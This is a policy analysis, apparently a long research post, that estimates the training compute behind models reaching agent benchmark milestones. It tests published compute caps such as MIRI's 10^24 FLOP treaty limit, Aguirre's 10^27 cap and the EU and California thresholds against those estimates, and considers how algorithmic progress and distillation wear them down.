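All three of Kaplan's additions also require a trained model. A regulator can use them to learn that an existing cap is too high, or that a company should not release or use a particular system, but they can't replace a limit that has to apply before training begins.

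## How far the calibration point moves

A limit that applies before training has to be a number of FLOP, and each milestone corresponds to at least one such number. The table gives the best estimate for each model, with the range in brackets where the uncertainty is large.

| Milestone and pass mark | First met | First model to pass | Its training compute (FLOP) | Cheapest model known to pass | Its training compute (FLOP) |
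|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50% | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (1.1–10 × 10^25) | gpt-oss-20b | 3–5 × 10^23 |
| Time horizon, 1 hour at 50% | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (1.1–10 × 10^25) | Not measured | Unknown |
| Time horizon, 1 hour at 80% | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 × 10^25 (up to 3 × 10^26) | Not measured | Unknown |
| Agent traces in 20% of GitHub projects | Winter 2025–26 | Probably Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 × 10^25 (up to 3 × 10^26) | Cannot be determined | Unknown |
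| OSWorld, 72.4% | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 × 10^25 (up to 3 × 10^26) | Holo3-35B-A3B | Above 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Time horizon, 8 hours at 50% | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 × 10^25 (up to 3 × 10^26) | Not measured | Unknown |
| FrontierCode 2.0, 50% | Not by November 2026 | None (Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%) | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 for Fable | None close | Unknown |

Repair scores can't fill the gaps in the time-horizon rows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested how well single benchmarks predict METR's horizons. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than assuming every model had the average horizon. The paper's combined scale, which merges 38 benchmarks and underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, explained 85 percent of the variation in horizons.

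Their formula equates a one-hour horizon with about 143 points on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released in July 2025, scores 145. Its pretraining used about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is weak evidence, since the same formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 37 minutes, while METR measured about an hour.

### Where the spread comes from

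A natural guess is that the first models to pass differ in training compute by about one order of magnitude, and that using the passing model with the least compute instead of the first one adds one or two more. The next table breaks down the spread by source.

| Choice | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone, among those already met | 2 | 0.3 |
| Milestone, from acting in a loop (GPT-4) to FrontierCode (Fable) | 14 | 1.2 |
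| First or cheapest model, software repair | 70–110 | 1.8–2.1 |
| First or cheapest model, computer use | Up to 110 | Up to 2.0 |
| Counting post-training or not | 1–2 | 0–0.3 |
| Counting a small model's teacher or not | 8–11 | 0.9–1.0 |
| One hour at 50% or 80%, first models to pass | 2 | 0.3 |
| One hour at 50% or 80%, with fixed algorithms | 13–35 | 1.1–1.5 |

The guess is right that the choice between the first model and the one trained with the least compute matters most, but it overstates how much the first models differ. Their training compute differs by a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty about Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, whose true figure could be three times higher or lower.

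That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the six milestones already met depend on only two series of models, both from Anthropic, and a slightly different result could have put another company's model first. Grok 4, for example, only just missed a two-hour horizon on METR's original tasks, and METR (2026) gives a range of 48 minutes to almost four hours for its horizon. If it had passed, the calibration point for two hours would have been 3.5 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the newer tasks, o3 would set the calibration point instead, at perhaps 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

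The eight-hour row is fragile in the same way. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, to about seven hours. A later model would then be the first to reach eight hours. If that model were Claude Mythos Preview, the calibration point could be around four times higher.

The counting rule makes little difference for most of the first models to pass, but it can matter much more for the model that passes with the least training compute. If gpt-oss-20b learned from a much larger model and the rule counts the teacher's compute, it is no longer the lowest-compute model to pass the software-repair milestone. DeepSeek-V3.1 might take its place, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP plus an undisclosed amount of post-training. The gap between the first model to pass and the lowest-compute one would then be about one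 order of magnitude instead of two, so the guess of "one or two" holds whether or not teachers are counted.

Reliability is the hardest source to estimate. With fixed algorithms, raising the required success rate on one-hour tasks from 50 to 80 percent should take 35 times as much compute on the power law that Whitfill and colleagues fitted, or 13 times on Ho and colleagues' figures. Both estimates assume that a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, but that ratio depends on the curve METR fits. METR says that failures on very easy tasks strongly affect its curve and tend to flatten it. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. If both changes applied in full to one model, its 50 percent horizon would be only 1.6 times its 80 percent horizon, and the 35-fold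 compute estimate would fall to about threefold.

These sources can't be added up. For example, counting teachers mostly affects the models trained with the least compute, and requiring a higher success rate partly amounts to setting a harder milestone. A regulator could defend anything from 3 × 10^23 FLOP (the lowest-compute model to pass the repair test, at the low end of its range) to 3 × 10^26 FLOP (the model closest to passing FrontierCode 2.0), a spread of three orders of magnitude.

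### Later models, less compute

Among the first models to pass each milestone, those that passed later milestones generally took more compute to train, because the leading companies were also enlarging their training runs. This pattern fails badly once other developers' models are included.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.9–2.4 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
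| phi-4 | December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | 130.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6–6 × 10^26 | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.5–5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 3–5 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 7 × 10^25 | 149.9 |

GPT-4 took about five times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored 13 points lower. The index has wide margins of error, but Epoch AI's range for R1 (135 to 141) lies entirely above its range for GPT-4 (115 to 133). GPT-4 and phi-4 have closer scores, and their ranges overlap almost completely.

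The index covers much more than agents, but tests of agents show the same inversion. On METR's newer tasks, the original GPT-4 has a time horizon of three and a half minutes. gpt-oss-20b, which passed the software-repair milestone, was trained with roughly a fiftieth of GPT-4's compute.

Training methods improved between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b, so a newer model did not necessarily take more compute to train. Any cap that permits a repeat of GPT-4's training run, which produced a chat assistant, also permits a repeat of gpt-oss-20b's, which used less compute. Even a harder pass mark can lower the calibration point, as raising the OSWorld mark to 80 percent would.

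### An hour and a day

The training-compute figures for the one-hour and one-day marks are also surprisingly close. Whitfill and colleagues' power law puts them about 97-fold apart if algorithms are held fixed, but the models that first crossed those marks differ only about twofold.

Ho and colleagues' results provide a second estimate of the fixed-algorithm gap. They relate a model's capability score (C) to its training compute (F) with the equation

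C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the average was 0.168. They also found that a model's 50 percent horizon, in minutes, is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). Putting the two equations together, with b fixed, makes the horizon proportional to

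F^(3.69 × 0.168) ≈ F^0.62.

An eight-hour horizon then takes 8^(1/0.62), or about 29, times as much compute as a one-hour horizon. Taken separately, the Llama generations give multiples from 17 to 109. The highest comes from Llama 3.1, one of the two families behind the estimate of 97, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

But algorithms also improved. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a year's progress would cut the gap from 29-fold to about fivefold. The adjusted gap is similar across the three Llama generations, at between 4-fold and 5.5-fold. When extra compute helped less in a generation, the estimated gap before this adjustment is larger, but so is the estimated share of past progress due to algorithms, and the two effects nearly cancel.

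The compute estimates are uncertain enough that a predicted fivefold gap is compatible with an observed twofold one. If Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours is right, algorithms would have had to improve about 27-fold in that year. That is within Ho and colleagues' full range, from no improvement to 50-fold, but far above their central estimate.

The choice of milestone therefore matters more than the first table suggests. A regulator sets a cap on a particular date, and by February 2026 a developer no longer needed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to build a one-hour agent. If the compute required fell sixfold a year, about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP would have been enough, a twelfth of the estimate for Opus 4.6. If it fell threefold a year, the figure would be about a sixth of that estimate. Compared on the same date, the one-hour and one-day milestones differ by around one order of magnitude,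 which matches the original guess. The gap in the first table is only twofold mainly because the model that reached the later milestone was built with a year's better methods.

### How long a calibration point lasts

The same progress wears out a cap. If the compute needed to reach a milestone falls by a factor r each year, and the regulator sets the cap a factor m below the calibration point, the cap keeps out models that meet the milestone for

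t = ln m / ln r years.

The two rates most worth comparing are threefold a year, close to Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5, and sixfold a year, from Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues got ninefold when they looked only at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones.

| Safety margin | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Expires at once | Expires at once | Expires at once |
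| 2-fold | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 31 months | 25 months |

At 50-fold a year, the top of the range Ho and colleagues give, a tenfold margin would last only seven months. Ho and colleagues are wary of the Llama 3.1 results behind the highest rates, but found no strong reason to exclude them.

A cap that nobody revises would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, while the most capable models improve by 0.55 units a year. Under a fixed cap, progress would therefore continue at a little over half its usual pace, which by their conversion is enough to triple time horizons every year. A cap that at first allowed only one-hour agents would allow eight-hour agents in just under two years, roughly half the time that Whitfill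 and colleagues' figures imply.

The low-compute models arrived much sooner than any of these rates predict. At sixfold a year, a hundredfold fall in the compute required should take 31 months. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to gpt-oss-20b in software repair took less than six months, and going from Opus 4.6 to Holo3 in computer use took less than two. One reason is that Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation. Another is that small developers can train for one kind of task, while the index measures many. The shelf lives in the table therefore apply best to general models trained without a stronger teacher. If a small developer specializes in one kind of task and has access to a strong model's outputs, a hundredfold margin may be gone within months.

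A single yearly rate may also be wrong for caps of different sizes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If many advances are like this, a cap near 10^23 would lose its effect more slowly than one near 10^26. But developers under a low cap would presumably start looking for methods that suit small runs, which few of them have much reason to do now.

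The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Nesov, replying to backslashN, supposes that pretraining methods that became available during the year gave about a threefold gain, which would cut the compute for a model like Fable 5.0 from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling several times faster than before, but Radar Digital reports that gains in measured capability have not sped up to match. According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish expects progress to accelerate even without much larger training runs, as AI systems take over more of the algorithms research. If he is right, all the periods in the table are too long.

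A regulator can respond by lowering the cap on a schedule. To keep the margin constant, the cap must halve every eight months if the compute needed to reach the milestone falls threefold a year, or every five months if it falls sixfold. But a cap that began at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and fell sixfold a year would be at 8 × 10^21 after two years. One A100, a chip from 2020, can do that much arithmetic in about ten months at full speed, so inspectors who count large clusters of chips could not enforce the limit.

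### Erring high and erring low

A cap set too high permits the agents it was meant to prevent. A cap of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP with no margin would allow every small model that has passed the repair or computer-use milestone, as well as a new model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Where developers release the parameters, much of the damage would be permanent, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

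This error has already occurred with a threshold for regulatory duties. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Missing a model is more serious under a ban, which would then have failed to prevent the agent from being built, than under such a law, where the developer escapes some duties.

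backslashN worries about a related failure, in which a capable model takes so little compute that the people enforcing an agreement never see the run. "Plan A", a proposal for an international agreement, would make developers share their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's compute figures bring the day when unwatched clusters become dangerous much closer. Nesov's reply is that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous, because models at the level of Fable would still take around 10^26 FLOP. The disagreement is really about the milestone. Someone who fears a one-hour agent should already be worried about small clusters, while someone who fears only the strongest models of 2026 has more time.

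A cap set too low forbids useful tools. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it would outlaw the training runs behind GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, along with any improvements in translation, medical advice or tutoring that might have come from larger runs. The loss would be smaller than this list suggests, because better methods reduce the compute needed to build equally capable tools. If the compute needed to match GPT-4's ability has fallen threefold a year since March 2023, a developer could now do it with about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it has fallen sixfold a year, less than a tenth of that would be enough. The faster rate fits phi-4, which matched or beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index after 21 months with about a twenty-sixth of the compute, although its training used text from GPT-4o. People could also keep using existing models, unless the law banned those as well.

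A government can also correct a cap set too low more easily than one set too high. If the feared agents turn out to be harmless, it can raise a low cap after a year, having delayed development by that year. Lowering a high cap stops new training runs but leaves the existing agents in circulation. This favours starting low for anyone who thinks the agents could do severe harm. For anyone who doubts it, starting low means accepting a certain loss, a year without better medical or scientific tools, to avoid a speculative one.

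The right row of the first table depends on the concern. People who mainly fear unattended software or hacking agents should use the repair test or the one-hour horizon. They should take the passing model trained with the least compute and count only its own compute, because a new developer could use existing models as teachers. That gives a few times 10^23 FLOP before any margin. For people who fear agents that can operate any office program, OSWorld is the better test, and the figure, based on Holo3, is somewhat higher. A government that objects only to agents able to carry out a full day's technical work would choose the eight-hour horizon. It would also have to pay for tests of small models, since the only available figure, 7 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from the first model to pass.

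People most worried about losing tools have reason to prefer calibrating the cap to the first model that passes a milestone based on adoption, FrontierCode or a horizon at 80 percent reliability. Adoption particularly appeals to them because it shows which products people would miss. These choices put the calibration point between 7 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, unless no model has met the chosen milestone, in which case the cap remains unset.

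Many tool-only advocates hold both concerns, and the training figures make it hard for them to choose a cap. Microsoft's phi-4, a small model that mostly answers questions, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. gpt-oss-20b, which can repair software by itself, took roughly half that, so a cap that allowed phi-4 would also allow gpt-oss-20b.

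## Published caps tested against the milestones

Two published proposals would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre puts it at 10^27. Both proposals aim to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so neither limit is based on a test of agents. A government that wanted a tool-only rule might still adopt one of these limits, so it matters which agents each would stop.

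### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, the latter mainly to stop anyone from greatly strengthening an existing model. Developers must declare any run above 10^22 FLOP, hand over the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

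People could keep using existing models of any size. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The coalition could also grant exemptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

MIRI explains the numbers with four main considerations. The first is that the limit should let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Too low a limit wastes a great deal of value and too high a limit is very dangerous, but MIRI writes that "nobody knows" how high is too high.

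The second consideration is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its training compute, but they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and it is hard to translate a loss into real-world abilities. MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

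The remaining considerations support a lower cap. The best models of 2025 seemed close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons and speeding up AI research. MIRI also thinks that such deep uncertainty calls for caution, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

MIRI set its limit below the models of 2025 as a precaution, although it did not consider them dangerous in the sense it cares about. It notes that someone worried about job losses might instead want to stop any improvement on existing models. A tool-only advocate is closer to that view, because the agents they worry about already exist.

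### What a 10^24 cap would stop

MIRI's cap would have blocked every model that was first to pass a milestone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first to pass the software-repair and one-hour milestones, used an estimated 34 times the permitted training compute. Claude Opus 4.6, the first to pass the computer-use and one-day milestones, used about 70 times the permitted amount. The cap therefore has a large safety margin when judged by the first models to pass. If the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to sixfold a year, a 34-fold margin lasts between two and just over three years.

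The cap is too high, judging by the models that passed with the least training compute. gpt-oss-20b passed the software-repair milestone with roughly 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap or less. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B would also fall under the cap if its pretraining was similar to that of the general model it resembles, which took 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Mistral's Devstral models are less certain to fall under it, because all 24 billion of their parameters are active. At that size, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train on about 7 trillion tokens, a fifth of what Alibaba used.

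Holo3, the small model that matched people at desktop work, probably also fits. Its base took perhaps 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, and H Company's further training would fall under the separate limit on post-training. For a model with 3 billion active parameters, that limit allows training on

10^23 / (6 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 trillion tokens,

which is hardly a constraint. The same limit is much tighter for large models. It would have blocked the extra pretraining behind DeepSeek-V3.1 and probably the reinforcement learning behind R1.

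So a 10^24 FLOP cap admits small coding agents only if the inspectors don't refuse them, which they could do because the training runs are all well above 10^22 FLOP. This power to refuse may be more useful than the ban itself to a government that wants to allow tools but not agents. No compute limit can allow phi-4 and stop gpt-oss-20b, but an inspector who reads the training code and data could tell that the first is a question-answering model and the second is a coding agent. The decision would then depend on the inspector's judgement of what counts as training an agent, and a compute limit was supposed to avoid that vagueness.

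The inspectors would also have to know about the run. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider impractical. The same cluster could complete a run the size of gpt-oss-20b's in seven months to a year. That run would be illegal without approval, but MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

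### Adding the teacher's compute

The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts an AI's own parameters. It does not mention the compute used to train or run a teacher model. If the coalition counted the teacher's training, Qwen3-30B-A3B's total would rise from 7 × 10^23 to between 5 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the limit. gpt-oss-20b would also exceed the limit if its teacher was as large as gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI has not given enough detail to determine whether it was. A cap that allows small coding agents could therefore block most of them if it also counted their teachers' compute.

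The omission matters because existing models stay in use and could serve as teachers. Under the draft, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the definition of training methods includes ways of generating data, so the coalition could address the omission by leaving distillation off the list. This would be easier to enforce than a count of the teacher's FLOP, but inspectors would still have to recognise model-written text.

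### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre proposes that no AI system be trained with more than 10^27 FLOP in total or run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. He chose the training cap because it was larger than the total for any system trained by March 2025, and says that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a different number. He gives no comparable derivation for the speed limit. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training cap in 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

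The speed limit would not restrict an individual agent. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 450 billion active parameters (Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 series) could produce

10^20 / (2 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 110 million tokens per second.

AISI found that agents use millions of tokens on hour-long tasks, so a single system could legally finish dozens of them every second. The limit is aimed at very large, very fast systems.

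The training cap is just as permissive. It is 29 times the estimated training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14 times that of Opus 4.6, and at least 2,000 times that of gpt-oss-20b. Counting teachers, as Aguirre's rule does, doesn't change the outcome, since even Qwen3-30B-A3B and its teacher together used less than a hundredth of the cap. Under either rule, the cap would have blocked none of the models known to have met a milestone.

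The closest case is Claude Mythos. *my picture of the present in ai* estimated its training compute at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming three months on about 200,000 H100s. Anthropic later said that public estimates were too high, and Nesov's more recent guess for the related Fable 5.0 is less than a quarter of that figure. He also guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. It may be the first Claude training run the cap would stop.

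Aguirre would control autonomy through liability and safety approval rather than through the caps. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, for harm done by systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A national authority would also have to approve the safety plan for such a system before it was trained. Developers could escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or "passive", which he defines as having very little ability to act or carry out multi-step tasks without people, even after modest modification. His proposal protects tools through this exemption, but a model that passes the one-hour or one-day mark would not count as passive.

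But he also offers an exemption based on compute alone, for models trained with at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow. If regulators set the exemption at 10^26 FLOP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would all qualify on the best estimates of their training compute. The developer of every agent that was first to meet one of the milestones already passed could then avoid strict liability without any argument about the agent's autonomy. To exclude small coding agents from the exemption as well, regulators would have to lower it to around 3 × 10^23 FLOP or drop it.

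### The legal thresholds on the same scale

The thresholds now in law lie between the two proposed bans, but they impose duties on developers without prohibiting training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties above that threshold. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to identify the developers that must, among other things, report serious safety incidents.

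The table compares the best estimates with all four numbers, as if each had applied when the developer trained the model.

| Model | Milestone | Above 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | Above 10^25 (EU duties) | Above 10^26 (California duties) | Above 10^27 (Aguirre's ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First: repair, one hour | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First: computer use, one day | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
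| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closest: FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| gpt-oss-20b | Cheapest: repair | No | No | No | No |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Cheapest: computer use | Probably not | No | No | No |

The EU's threshold almost perfectly separates the first models to reach each milestone from those that reached it with the least training compute. That suits a law about the largest developers, but a ban at the same threshold would stop GPT-4, which is mainly a chat assistant, and allow small agents that can repair software. Nearly all the agents in the table fall below California's threshold.

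A proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs has drawn the opposite complaint, that it is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it about a hundred times too low to match leading models and warned of costs for smaller developers. Four days later, Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, so the gap for those models is less than tenfold. The worry about small developers is also hard to reconcile with the small agents in the table, which are far below the threshold. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, so a 10^25 run would cost roughly ten million.

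### Does the disclosure undermine compute agreements?

Anthropic's disclosure also set off an argument about treaties. The user backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. The main target was Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scheme to delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded from the disclosure that frontier models need less compute than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. Both make secret projects easier, so a pause could not last as long.

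Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The next table uses their assumption that an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic runs at half its maximum speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 × 10^23 | gpt-oss-20b | 35–60 |
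| 10^24 | MIRI's limit | 120 |
| 3.4 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,000 |
| 7 × 10^25 | Claude Opus 4.6, revised estimate | 8,000 |
| 3 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier guess; Fable 5.0 | 35,000 |

The revised estimate shrinks the cluster needed to train Opus 4.6 from one that would be hard to hide to one slightly below the size that Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably find. A cheater willing to wait a little over a year could finish the same run with only 2,000 H100s. backslashN is right that this is a real loss for any agreement meant to prevent models of that level.

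Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which can also be expressed in chips. If those capabilities first appear in models like Fable 5.0, his figure of about 10^26 FLOP equals around 12,000 H100s running for 100 days. If a small agent that can repair software, such as gpt-oss-20b, is already too dangerous, a few dozen chips are enough, and had been for more than a year before Anthropic published anything.

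The disclosure is less of a problem for MIRI's draft than for Plan A, because the draft's limit was already far below 10^26 FLOP. But it does mean the limit would delay a model of Opus 4.6's level for less time. Under the revised guess at Opus 4.6's training compute, algorithms would need to become 70 times more efficient to train such a model with less than 10^24 FLOP, rather than 300 times under the earlier guess. That shortens the delay by about ten months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 16 months if it improves threefold.

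### Research bans, adjustable limits and margins

That calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving, which MIRI's draft tries to prevent. It would outlaw research that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used no new methods. Scher and colleagues are "not excited" about restricting research but see no alternative. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. A research ban would also make FLOP a better measure of capability, since changing methods cause much of the mismatch between the two.

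Scher and colleagues think the ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. That argument has weakened because the draft leaves existing models in use, and Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. Scher and colleagues accept that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train it, but their draft concentrates on training. A treaty signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls on use.

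Both proposals let officials change the limits. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Inspectors would test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, which should give some warning that smaller runs were becoming dangerous. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less compute each year, and says a limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable AI followed the same trend.

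MIRI also answers that its starting point is conservative enough to allow for a delay of one or two years before any treaty takes effect, but the delay may be longer. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose shifting companies' compute away from capabilities research from January 2027. They estimate that this would gain about a year, which they say governments should use to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If methods improved three- to sixfold during that year, negotiators would have to cut the 10^24 limit to between 1.7 and 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to preserve its margin. The lower limit would probably block a repeat of gpt-oss-20b's training run, but by then a developer might need only a fraction of that run's compute to build an equally good agent.
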